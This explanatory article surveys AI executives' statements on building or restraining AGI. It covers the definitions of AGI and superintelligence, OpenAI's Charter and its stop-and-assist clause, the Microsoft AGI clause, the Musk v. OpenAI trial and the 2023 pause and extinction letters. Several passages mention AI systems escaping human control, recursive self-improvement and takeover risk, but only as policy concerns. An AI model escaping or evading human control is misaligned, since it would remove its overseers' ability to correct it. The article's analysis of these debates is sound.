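# What AI Industry Leaders Have Said About Building or Restraining Artificial General Intelligence, and How It Has Been Read

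## The terms, the companies and the kinds of statement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies are trying to build it, and several of the people who run them have warned for years that it could end in catastrophe. Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June, while he was helping to found the company, he said that AI would most likely bring about the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Lovely's *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk* includes both remarks. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that on November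 30, 2026, Altman called for limits on how smart AI systems may become relative to people.

Such statements carry unusual weight because for a long time little else bound the companies. Pillay (2025) pointed out in *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* that most developers had safety policies and had made voluntary commitments to the US government, but none of this was legally binding. Legislatures have since passed some rules, but much still depends on what a dozen or so people say they will do, and they do not all use the same words for the same things.

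### What the words mean

Each company defines AGI for itself. OpenAI's Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles, defines it in economic terms as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this definition would mean listing the work that people pay for and checking whether machines, without someone directing them, do most of it better than people.

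Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers to avoid the term "artificial general intelligence" because he finds it imprecise and too close to science fiction. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote instead about "powerful AI", which he described as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics and engineering. It could use a computer as a remote worker would and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. Pillay reports that when Amodei restated the idea in February 2025, he compared such systems to a new country full of highly intelligent people.

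Two speakers can disagree about whether AGI has arrived while agreeing on all the facts, because their definitions differ. Suppose a company builds a system that handles insurance claims, bookkeeping, customer support and routine programming better than the people who do those jobs now, but that has never produced an original scientific result. If most paid work is office work of this kind, OpenAI could call the system AGI. Amodei could not call it powerful AI, because it falls far short of a Nobel laureate in every field. A system that proves new theorems and designs drugs at the speed and scale Amodei has in mind, but has no body, would meet his description. It might not meet OpenAI's, because the Charter doesn't specify whether nursing, cooking and building count as "economically valuable work". (Pillay's shorthand for what Altman and Elon Musk expect, any job that a person can do with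 just a laptop, excludes physical work.)

Money has depended on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early backer, once contained a clause under which Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI built AGI, and OpenAI's own board could decide when that had happened. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that OpenAI executives saw the clause as a way to get a better deal. Two months later Altman said that AGI would probably come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". Lovely connects the remark to the clause and concludes that OpenAI had a strong incentive to declare AGI early. Altman had an interest in the definition, though the timing does not show that he loosened it for the sake of the contract. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had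 built AGI.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Altman distinguished it from AGI in his December 2024 remark. He expected AGI to leave the world mostly as it was, with a long stretch of further progress before superintelligence, and he placed many of the safety concerns in that later period. "Superintelligence" covers a very wide range of ability. On a podcast in February 2025, Musk spoke of AI smarter than the smartest human, and then of AI smarter than all humans combined. A system could reach the first level and remain very far from the second. Altman has also used "smarter" too loosely for the word to be much use. Asked on Fox News in December 2024 about tools that outgrow their makers, he replied that the internet was already smarter than any one person. A limit like the one he proposed in November 2026 would need a much narrower definition,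 since somebody would have to measure it.

*Open-ended learning* is learning that goes on acquiring new abilities without a fixed task or end point. An open-ended learner would pick up one game, then another, then perhaps something that nobody had set it to learn. DeepMind's early game-playing programs learned only to raise their scores in games like Pong and Space Invaders, and were useless for anything else. Lovely, citing Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, recounts a dinner at which Mark Zuckerberg and his colleagues told Musk not to worry about the programs for that reason. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, seemed to mean something like open-ended learning when he described a "doomsday" AI that gets loose, learns by itself and begins making its own decisions. He said that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop.

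*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable successors, with less and less human work. A company has its current model write code and run experiments for the next one. If the next model is better at that work, the following round needs fewer people and may go faster, though limited computing power and the time experiments take can still slow it down. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which models build more powerful versions of themselves with no human involvement. Because the human share can shrink gradually, two people may agree on how much research the models do and still disagree about whether self-improvement has "started". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has said that once AI does the research, a lead of a few months over rivals can grow.

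### The companies and their leaders

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Altman is its chief executive, Greg Brockman its president and Jakub Pachocki its chief scientist, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, published in December 2026. The board removed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after staff and investors supported him. Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, was founded by people who left OpenAI, including Amodei and Jack Clark, who often speaks for the company on policy. Both companies depend on selling access to their latest models, so a delay costs them revenue.

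Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and ran it until August 5, 2026. He then handed over daily operations and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Google's parent, Alphabet. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published in July 2026, counts him among the chief executives, which was correct at the time. Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu would run Google DeepMind as senior vice president and report to Pichai. Hassabis's statements can now commit Google to less, because he can no longer slow a model down himself and instead advises the people who can.

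Zuckerberg runs Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earns its money from advertising, and has released several of its AI models for anyone to download. Satya Nadella is chief executive of Microsoft, which has backed OpenAI and builds its own models. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI business and announced a superintelligence team there in November 2025.

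Musk co-founded OpenAI, but fell out with Altman and sued the company. His competing company, xAI, which he set up in 2023, makes the Grok models. NDTV Profit's *'Mistake Corrected'* (2026) calls him chief executive of xAI, while Entrepreneur Middle East's *From Elon Musk to Sam Altman* (2026), covering the same event, calls him chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX. Both titles are reasonable because xAI has merged with SpaceX, and the AI business is now also called SpaceXAI.

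Nvidia designs the chips that much of the industry, including OpenAI and xAI, uses to train its models, so it profits whichever company is ahead and would lose sales if they all slowed down. Huang left Nvidia in November 2026 amid allegations about his personal relationships and national security. CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026) reported that the board voted unanimously to bring him back eleven days later, on November 23. He was CEO again when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*.

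Not all of these people sound alarmed. Huang told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about AI, and compared it to a microwave oven. Nadella said the same year that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". The gravest warnings have come mostly from Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk, who each founded or co-founded a company to build the technology they warned about.

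### Five kinds of statement

Critics and defenders of these leaders often misunderstand one another because they judge predictions as if they were promises, or the reverse. Sorting the statements by what would count against them helps avoid this confusion.

A *declared goal* is a statement of what the speaker is trying to do. Hassabis wrote to his staff in August 2026 that he had been "working towards AGI my whole life". That statement would still be true if AGI never arrived. Evidence against a declared goal comes from budgets and staffing. A company that declared AGI its goal while moving its researchers and computing power to something else would have misdescribed its aim.

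A *forecast* needs a date and a description of what will happen, or nobody can score it. Musk gave a date for AI smarter than all humans combined, "around 2029 or 2030", but no test, and it is hard to think of one that he and a skeptic would both accept in advance. Altman's "sooner than most people in the world think" has neither a date nor a test.

*Warnings* are harder to prove wrong. In October 2023 Amodei put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10 and 25 percent. If nothing of the kind happens, he may still have been right, just as rolling a three does not refute a one-in-six chance of a six. His figure also covers several dangers (a model that malfunctions, people or states that misuse one, conflict between states, a society that cannot cope), so quoting it as the probability of an AI takeover misreads him.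 Evidence about the mechanism can undermine a warning, such as the discovery of a reliable way to keep these systems under control. Whether the speaker believes the warning is a separate question. By November 2024 Amodei would not give a number and said that the last thing to do was slow down. Lovely, who thinks Amodei is the most genuinely worried of the executives apart from Musk, notes that his tone became more optimistic as his company grew. He may have been adjusting his message to suit his business, or he may have grown tired of a crude question.

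A *conditional commitment* is a promise to pause, slow down or help a rival that applies only if a stated condition is met. OpenAI's Charter contains a well-known one. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a newer one from a post that Altman and Brockman published on November 30, 2026, which says the company "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control of its future. OpenAI can break this promise only by going ahead when the condition holds, so until then it can build as fast as it likes. Nobody has said who decides when control is at stake, and Diario TI observes that the two men did not say who would check that laboratories respected the proposed limits, or what would happen if one did not. Anthropic announced the same day that it would wait 14 days before using a new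 frontier model to improve future ones. That wait may be too short to achieve much, but an auditor with access to the company's records could tell whether Anthropic had kept its promise.

The last kind of statement is the *request for regulation*. Amodei, for example, wants a federal agency that can block the release of a dangerous model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A request can't be true or false, but it can be compared with what the company does when a legislature takes up a bill of that kind, especially one that would burden the company. The exact wording of the request also matters. Altman urged Congress to regulate AI in May 2023, but according to a summary of a conversation with him that month, which its publisher later took down at OpenAI's request, he favored rules for future models and said regulating existing ones would be a big mistake. His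 later opposition to rules on current models would be less surprising to someone who had read the summary than to someone who had heard only his appeal to Congress.

A single document can contain most of these kinds of statement. In the November 30 post, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and warn that even a perfectly aligned system (one that shares human values) might escape human control. They also make their conditional commitment and ask the industry for common standards. The company could keep that commitment fully even if the warning turned out to be mistaken.

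People have offered several explanations for why leaders talk this way, some of which can be true together. One is that the warnings are sincere, and leaders build the technology anyway because they expect someone less careful to do it otherwise. Another is that the warnings are marketing, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Some argue that talk of future catastrophe draws attention from the harms AI does now. Others suspect regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain; Axios reports this fear about certification schemes that large companies could afford and startups could not. Still others, including Helen Toner, a Georgetown researcher and former OpenAI board member, attribute the talk mainly to competition. Toner told Pillay that public idealism often differs from the "hard-nosed business logic" behind the decisions.

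## OpenAI's Charter and its promise to stop competing

### Why the founders wanted a rival to Google

Altman, Musk, Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others started OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015. Google had bought DeepMind the year before, and they did not want Google to be the only company with a serious chance of building AGI. In a May 2015 email, released through Musk's later lawsuit, Altman told Musk that he saw almost no way to stop people from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world. Lovely quotes another line that the lawsuit attributes to Altman: "Obviously we'd comply with/aggressively support all regulation."

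Some of the distrust concerned Larry Page, the Google co-founder who was then its chief executive. Lovely cites several sources for the claim that Page privately dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist" and thought of superintelligence as "just the next step in evolution". These are second-hand accounts of private conversations, so they may reflect Page's reputation more than his views. DeepMind's founders had also worried about control. According to Cade Metz's book, which Lovely excerpts, they told Zuckerberg they would not sell their laboratory without an independent ethics board to oversee their AGI, and he balked.

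In September 2017, while OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit arm, Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". He said that he and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Hassabis would create one, but that the structure Musk wanted would let Musk become a dictator. Musk left in 2018 after he failed to persuade the other leaders, according to Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

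The nonprofit form was supposed to settle whom the company answered to. "We don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders", Altman said in 2017. Brockman went further and said that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI", but for AGI to go well. *An Open Letter*, by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes both remarks. They fit poorly with the 2015 email, because someone who mainly wants to beat Google has to care who builds AGI first, and Brockman was saying that OpenAI did not need to be the one.

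### What OpenAI promised in 2018

OpenAI tried to satisfy both wishes in its Charter, published in April 2018. It wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI. It worried about the last stage of development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. People usually call this the stop-and-assist clause.

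In the next passage, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy for safety would not be enough. This is compatible with its promise to stop competing, since the promise would help only if OpenAI was near the front. Suppose the leading laboratory wants six months to test a system before going further, and a rival is two months behind. The leader would lose its place by taking that time, unless the rival withdrew and lent its researchers. A laboratory that was years behind would not give the leader more time by withdrawing. The argument is weaker when there are many competitors, because if one of five companies withdraws, the leader still has three rivals.

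The terms are loose. OpenAI did not say whose values count or who decides whether a project is value-aligned, so in practice OpenAI decides. Almost any competitor could fail this test. Even a company that is careful about accidents could, in OpenAI's opinion, plan to use AGI for the wrong government or shareholders.

OpenAI said that a typical condition for treating a project as "close" to building AGI might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and left the details to case-by-case agreements. This threshold is fairly demanding, and it applies to each project separately. Suppose three rivals each have an independent 30 percent chance of reaching AGI within two years. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. AGI would probably be less than two years away, yet none of the three would meet the condition. So the suggested condition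 is least likely to be met in a close race among several companies, when the worry about safety would be most acute.

The project must also come close to AGI *before* OpenAI does. An outsider might be able to estimate how close a rival is, but would need access to OpenAI's unreleased models to tell whether the rival was ahead. The people who have that access would have to admit that OpenAI was behind.

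OpenAI didn't explain what assistance would involve. It might lend computing power or staff, or hand over model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but the other company would have to want the help. The promise might also cause legal trouble. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. They built their complaint from public statements, as Stan reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). The suit may well fail, but a signed agreement by one laboratory to stop competing with another would presumably give such plaintiffs much better evidence.

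### Did the condition hold in 2026?

Anthropic is the natural company to test the clause on. In March 2025 it told the White House that it expected powerful AI, in Amodei's sense, in late 2026 or early 2027. That was within two years, and Anthropic presumably thought such AI was more likely than not to arrive by then. For work done at a computer, Amodei's description is also more demanding than the Charter's definition of AGI. By Anthropic's forecast, then, AGI was close enough to meet the clause's timing from the spring of 2025. But the forecast was about when such systems would exist, and Anthropic did not claim a better-than-even chance of building them before everyone else.

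OpenAI could easily reply that it reached AGI first. At the launch of its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, Brockman said "Welcome to the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The critical newsletter Tech Trenches quotes these remarks from Axios in *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. If Brockman was right, no rival had reached AGI before OpenAI, and the company owed nobody its help. But he was giving a personal opinion, and OpenAI did not support it with its most relevant test, GDPval, which measures performance on economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Tech Trenches points out that the launch materials left it out. A high score would have been more relevant than a mathematics benchmark, but it would not have proved that Astra met the Charter's definition, since GDPval consists of separate tasks and most jobs go on for months.

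Even if Astra falls short of AGI, OpenAI can deny that Anthropic is ahead. It made a similar case to investors in April 2026, claiming that it had added computing capacity faster than Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). More computing capacity doesn't prove that a company is closer to AGI, but OpenAI decides how much weight to give it.

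So the condition arguably held on Anthropic's forecast but not on OpenAI's view of itself, and OpenAI's view is the one that matters under the Charter. OpenAI's conduct gives little reason to think it was looking for a project to help. In late 2022 Altman heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told employees to rush out a competing one; ChatGPT came out two weeks later. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* attributes this account to four people familiar with the matter. While raising $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, OpenAI asked investors to stop backing several competitors, The Information reported. These included Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, the laboratory Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. Investors were free to ignore the request, and one large investor said OpenAI's objection alone would not stop them from backing a rival. Still, OpenAI was trying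 to limit funding for two companies that seem as good candidates as any for a "safety-conscious project".

In a briefing to staff that The Information reported in October 2026, Altman described three ways the race could end. In one, which he called the "Demis plan" after Hassabis, the main laboratories would merge their research or channel it through an international consortium. He reportedly preferred another, an inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would leave the companies separate. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, which relays the report, adds that he told staff OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors.

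### How the wording changed, and whether the clause still stands

In 2023 Altman still cited the clause in OpenAI's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The essay listed it among the features of the company's structure meant to keep its incentives sound, along with a cap on shareholders' returns and a nonprofit that could override the business. The paraphrase, "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them", is a little softer than the original, because it could mean cooperating on safety research while continuing to sell products. The essay also defines AGI differently, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no reference to economic work. In other respects OpenAI was offering more than in 2018. It wanted independent audits before releases, and thought that the most advanced laboratories might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased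 the computing power used for new models.

In his essays of 2025 Altman wrote more about what would follow AGI. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* quotes his claim in one of them, *The Gentle Singularity*, that "humanity is close to building digital superintelligence". He proposed in that essay solving the alignment problem (getting AI systems to act on what people want over the long term) and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country held too much of it. When OpenAI published the Charter in 2018, it was afraid that competitors would rush, but by 2025 Altman was writing more about the danger of a single winner.

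OpenAI also shortened the mission statement in its tax filings, as Willison found for *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026). The 2023 version still included the aim of building AI that "safely benefits humanity", without being constrained by a need for financial return. The 2024 version is one sentence stating that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, treats the loss of "safely" as part of the company's turn to profit. That may be right, but the new sentence is nearly word for word the mission in the 2018 Charter, and that mission never contained "safely". The Charter dealt with safety in separate commitments, so what happened to those matters more than the loss of the word.

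On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not mention stop-and-assist. In the nearest passage, Altman predicts that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". He expects OpenAI to cooperate for a while and then carry on, whereas in 2018 it committed to giving up its own project in favor of someone else's. Altman also promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not explain why the Charter's most distinctive promise was missing.

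Euronews (2026) took the new principles to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. It also quoted a blog post from the same month that suggests a reason. Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy was "for no one to have the ring". If that is the main danger, helping one project finish first is a bad idea, because whoever runs it would hold that power alone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the November 2026 essay proposing limits on superintelligence, likewise credits competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. The argument is respectable and doesn't depend on OpenAI's profits, though it does favor OpenAI continuing to compete. It also leaves the problem of 2018 unsolved, since several companies that share the power can still rush one another.

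OpenAI has never announced that it was withdrawing the Charter, which was still on its website in June 2026. That month OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda that its work "is guided by five core principles", meaning the new ones. But the Charter may have more legal weight now than in 2018 because of how OpenAI restructured. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the business. The business became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) that October. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, obtained concessions meant to ensure that the company would put safety first and use charitable assets for their intended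 purpose.

One of these concessions requires the corporation to adopt the Charter as its principles for carrying out its mission, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026). The coalition asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that it still stood by stop-and-assist, and to describe how it had prepared for it. If the coalition reads the agreements correctly, OpenAI has promised two states that it will follow the Charter while its chief executive publishes a different set of principles. An attorney general could at least ask about this, but winning a case would be much harder, because OpenAI could point to the Charter's phrases "might be" and "case-by-case" and say that it had never faced a project that qualified.

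The nonprofit is the other body that could insist on the clause. Its safety committee can halt a model's release, and the corporation's directors must consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in 2026 that it had formally asked for a delay twice, which Not For Private Gain accepts as encouraging. The coalition is more worried about independence, since most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the corporation's board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, another review by critics, two of the nonprofit's eleven directors served only on its board after OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on September 9. Stopping work to help a competitor would cost the corporation's investors enormously, and the other nine directors would have to vote on it while owing duties to both organizations.

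### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

Stop-and-assist remained a statement of intent, but OpenAI wrote AGI into a commercial contract. It announced its partnership with Microsoft in July 2019 and said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. Microsoft would lose access once OpenAI reached AGI, a term meant to keep a company like Microsoft from misusing AGI, according to the New York Times report that Lovely cites. This fits the fears of 2015 quite well, since OpenAI took a technology giant's money on terms that would deny it the final product.

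The Charter's definition was hard to use for this. Nobody had a list of "most economically valuable work", and billions of dollars could depend on whether a system did 49 percent of it or 51. In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, as The Information reported in December 2024. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) sets out this agreement alongside the public statements. The new test was easier to apply, but it measured earning potential instead of the ability to do work, so an unremarkable but very popular product might pass it, and a system that outperformed everyone could fail if OpenAI gave it away.

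Microsoft wanted the clause removed. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* says the companies discussed a compromise that would replace AGI with "artificial superintelligence", a more distant threshold. In October 2025 they settled on the independent panel instead, so OpenAI could no longer free itself from the contract by a vote of its own board. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until the panel verified that OpenAI had built AGI, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or 2030, whichever came first.

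The panel's role lasted about six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged. On April 27, the day after Altman published the new principles, they announced an amended deal (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. The share is 20 percent, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. The payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause was dead. Brockman confirmed it in September, saying that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

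Brockman's "we're there" is therefore weaker evidence than a formal declaration of AGI would have been between October 2025 and April 2026. During that period, a declaration would have sent OpenAI's claim to a panel of experts and put Microsoft's rights at stake, so the company would have needed to be ready to defend it. By September 2026, nothing in the contract depended on the term, so Brockman could use it freely.

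### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk tried another way to make OpenAI's early promises legally binding. According to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026), he sued in March 2024 over the $38 million he had donated, and refiled in federal court a few months later. He said he had given the money to a nonprofit that would develop AI for the good of humanity, and that Altman and Brockman had then turned it into a business and enriched themselves. His main claims were breach of charitable trust (using a charitable gift for something other than its purpose) and unjust enrichment. The case was about the founding mission and the nonprofit form, so the jury did not have to consider whether OpenAI should ever stop competing.

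PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports the defense by OpenAI's founders that Musk had always known about their plans. The emails of 2017 support them, since Musk was himself negotiating over a for-profit structure at the time. OpenAI's lawyers also called the suit a tactic to slow down a competitor. Musk denied it, but The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* observes that the timing of his filings did little to help him, because by then he had a competing company. Whatever his motive, his complaint about a broken promise could still be valid.

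The trial in Oakland, California, lasted about three weeks. On May 18, 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The time limit for suing was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury found that Musk had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims.

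The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI kept its word. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that if Musk had sued in time, the jurors would have gone on to consider whether the co-founders misappropriated his donations and broke promises to him. Musk emphasized this, writing "The only question is WHEN they did it!", and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Free Press Journal's *The judge & jury never actually ruled on the merits*. Judge Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date on which Musk learned of the plans is a question of fact. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the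 case "on the spot".

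## The two open letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on OpenAI and every other laboratory to stop training larger models. It was dated March 22, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Musk signed it, a year before he sued OpenAI, but nobody who ran a leading laboratory did. On May 30, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, but not Musk, signed a one-sentence public warning that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

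### What each letter asked for

The March signatories asked all laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every important developer. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent experts would audit them. The signatories worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They also quoted OpenAI's suggestion, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, of an eventual limit on the growth of computing power, and wrote that they agreed and that the point for it was "now".

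Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign open letter* that the signatories had not defined a model's "power" or explained how anyone would verify a pause. The institute later suggested measuring power by the computation used in training. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that existing products could stay on the market and that the institute was not calling for a halt to all AI research.

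Because GPT-4 was the threshold, the pause would have affected OpenAI first. A company that had not yet matched GPT-4 could have kept training until it caught up.

The May sentence, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide dangers. It contains no policy, deadline or company name. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit center, defended its brevity, saying that a longer text can bury its main point and that "people might object to small details". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, suspected that the lack of detail strongly attracted people like Altman and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting their next steps. Both explanations are probably right. Hundreds of academics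 with nothing to sell also found it easier to agree on one sentence than on a program, but only the heads of laboratories would have had to stop work because of the March letter.

### Who signed

Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were the best-known names on the March letter. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers, also signed it. So did two chief executives of AI companies: Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, known for an image generator, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, a small laboratory. Neither company had a language model close to GPT-4, so a pause would have had little effect on them. The letter had about 1,100 signatures when the press first reported it and eventually had more than 31,000.

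The May signatories included Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Sutskever of OpenAI, Suleyman (who then ran the startup Inflection AI) and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google and had not signed in March, also signed. Bengio, Russell and Mostaque signed both texts. Bill Gates had declined to sign the March letter because he did not think asking one group to pause would solve the problem, but he signed the May statement. Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, two co-founders of Musk's xAI, also signed the May statement.

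Zuckerberg, Nadella, Pichai and Huang signed neither letter. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also signed neither. IT Brew (2023) noted that he had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, who both signed in May. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) specifically mentioned that no leader from Meta had signed, and CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon.

### No laboratory paused

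None of the major companies did what the March letter asked, as CBS News later reported. Altman objected that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also complained in April that an earlier draft had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said. If that was true, OpenAI would have lost little by pausing training for six months, so the immediate loss is a weaker explanation for his refusal. He may have been unwilling to let outsiders verify what OpenAI was training or decide when it should stop.

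Anthropic neither agreed nor refused. On the day of the first reports, its spokesperson called it "helpful that people are beginning to debate different approaches" to safety and sent Kahn a link to an old blog post. In 2026 Amodei said that slowing down had made little sense for the models of 2023. This is a reasonable judgment of the systems then on sale, which made many mistakes but could do little on their own. It is a weaker answer to the letter, because the signatories accepted GPT-4 and wanted six months to prepare for its successors. In July 2026 Amodei signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", along with Pachocki of OpenAI and more than 1,200 other employees of AI laboratories. They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Fortune (2026), but signing did not oblige anyone to slow down.

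Others rejected the pause for reasons that had little to do with their own laboratories. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the company Landing AI, called it "a terrible idea" because advanced AI was already helping in education, health care and food. He thought only governments could enforce a moratorium, and that doing so would be anticompetitive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, said six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt, but no government imposed one.

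### Musk's warnings and his own company

Musk warned about AI long before he had an AI company to promote. In 2014 he said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He was an early supporter of the Future of Life Institute, founded that year, according to Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025). He then became OpenAI's biggest initial donor, and later criticized it for creating a for-profit arm and taking billions from Microsoft. By 2023 he was saying AI would hit people "like an asteroid" and might "go Terminator".

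Musk was also founding a competitor, xAI, which he registered in Nevada on March 9, 2023, about two weeks before the date on the pause letter, and announced in July. Fortune (2023) reported that he presented it as a way to "understand the universe" and to prevent human extinction. He reasoned that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to destroy humanity, because people are an interesting part of it. This is a weak basis for safety, since an AI could find people interesting and still take away their control over their own lives. It also depends on developers being able to give an AI that kind of curiosity, which is much of the problem that worries safety researchers.

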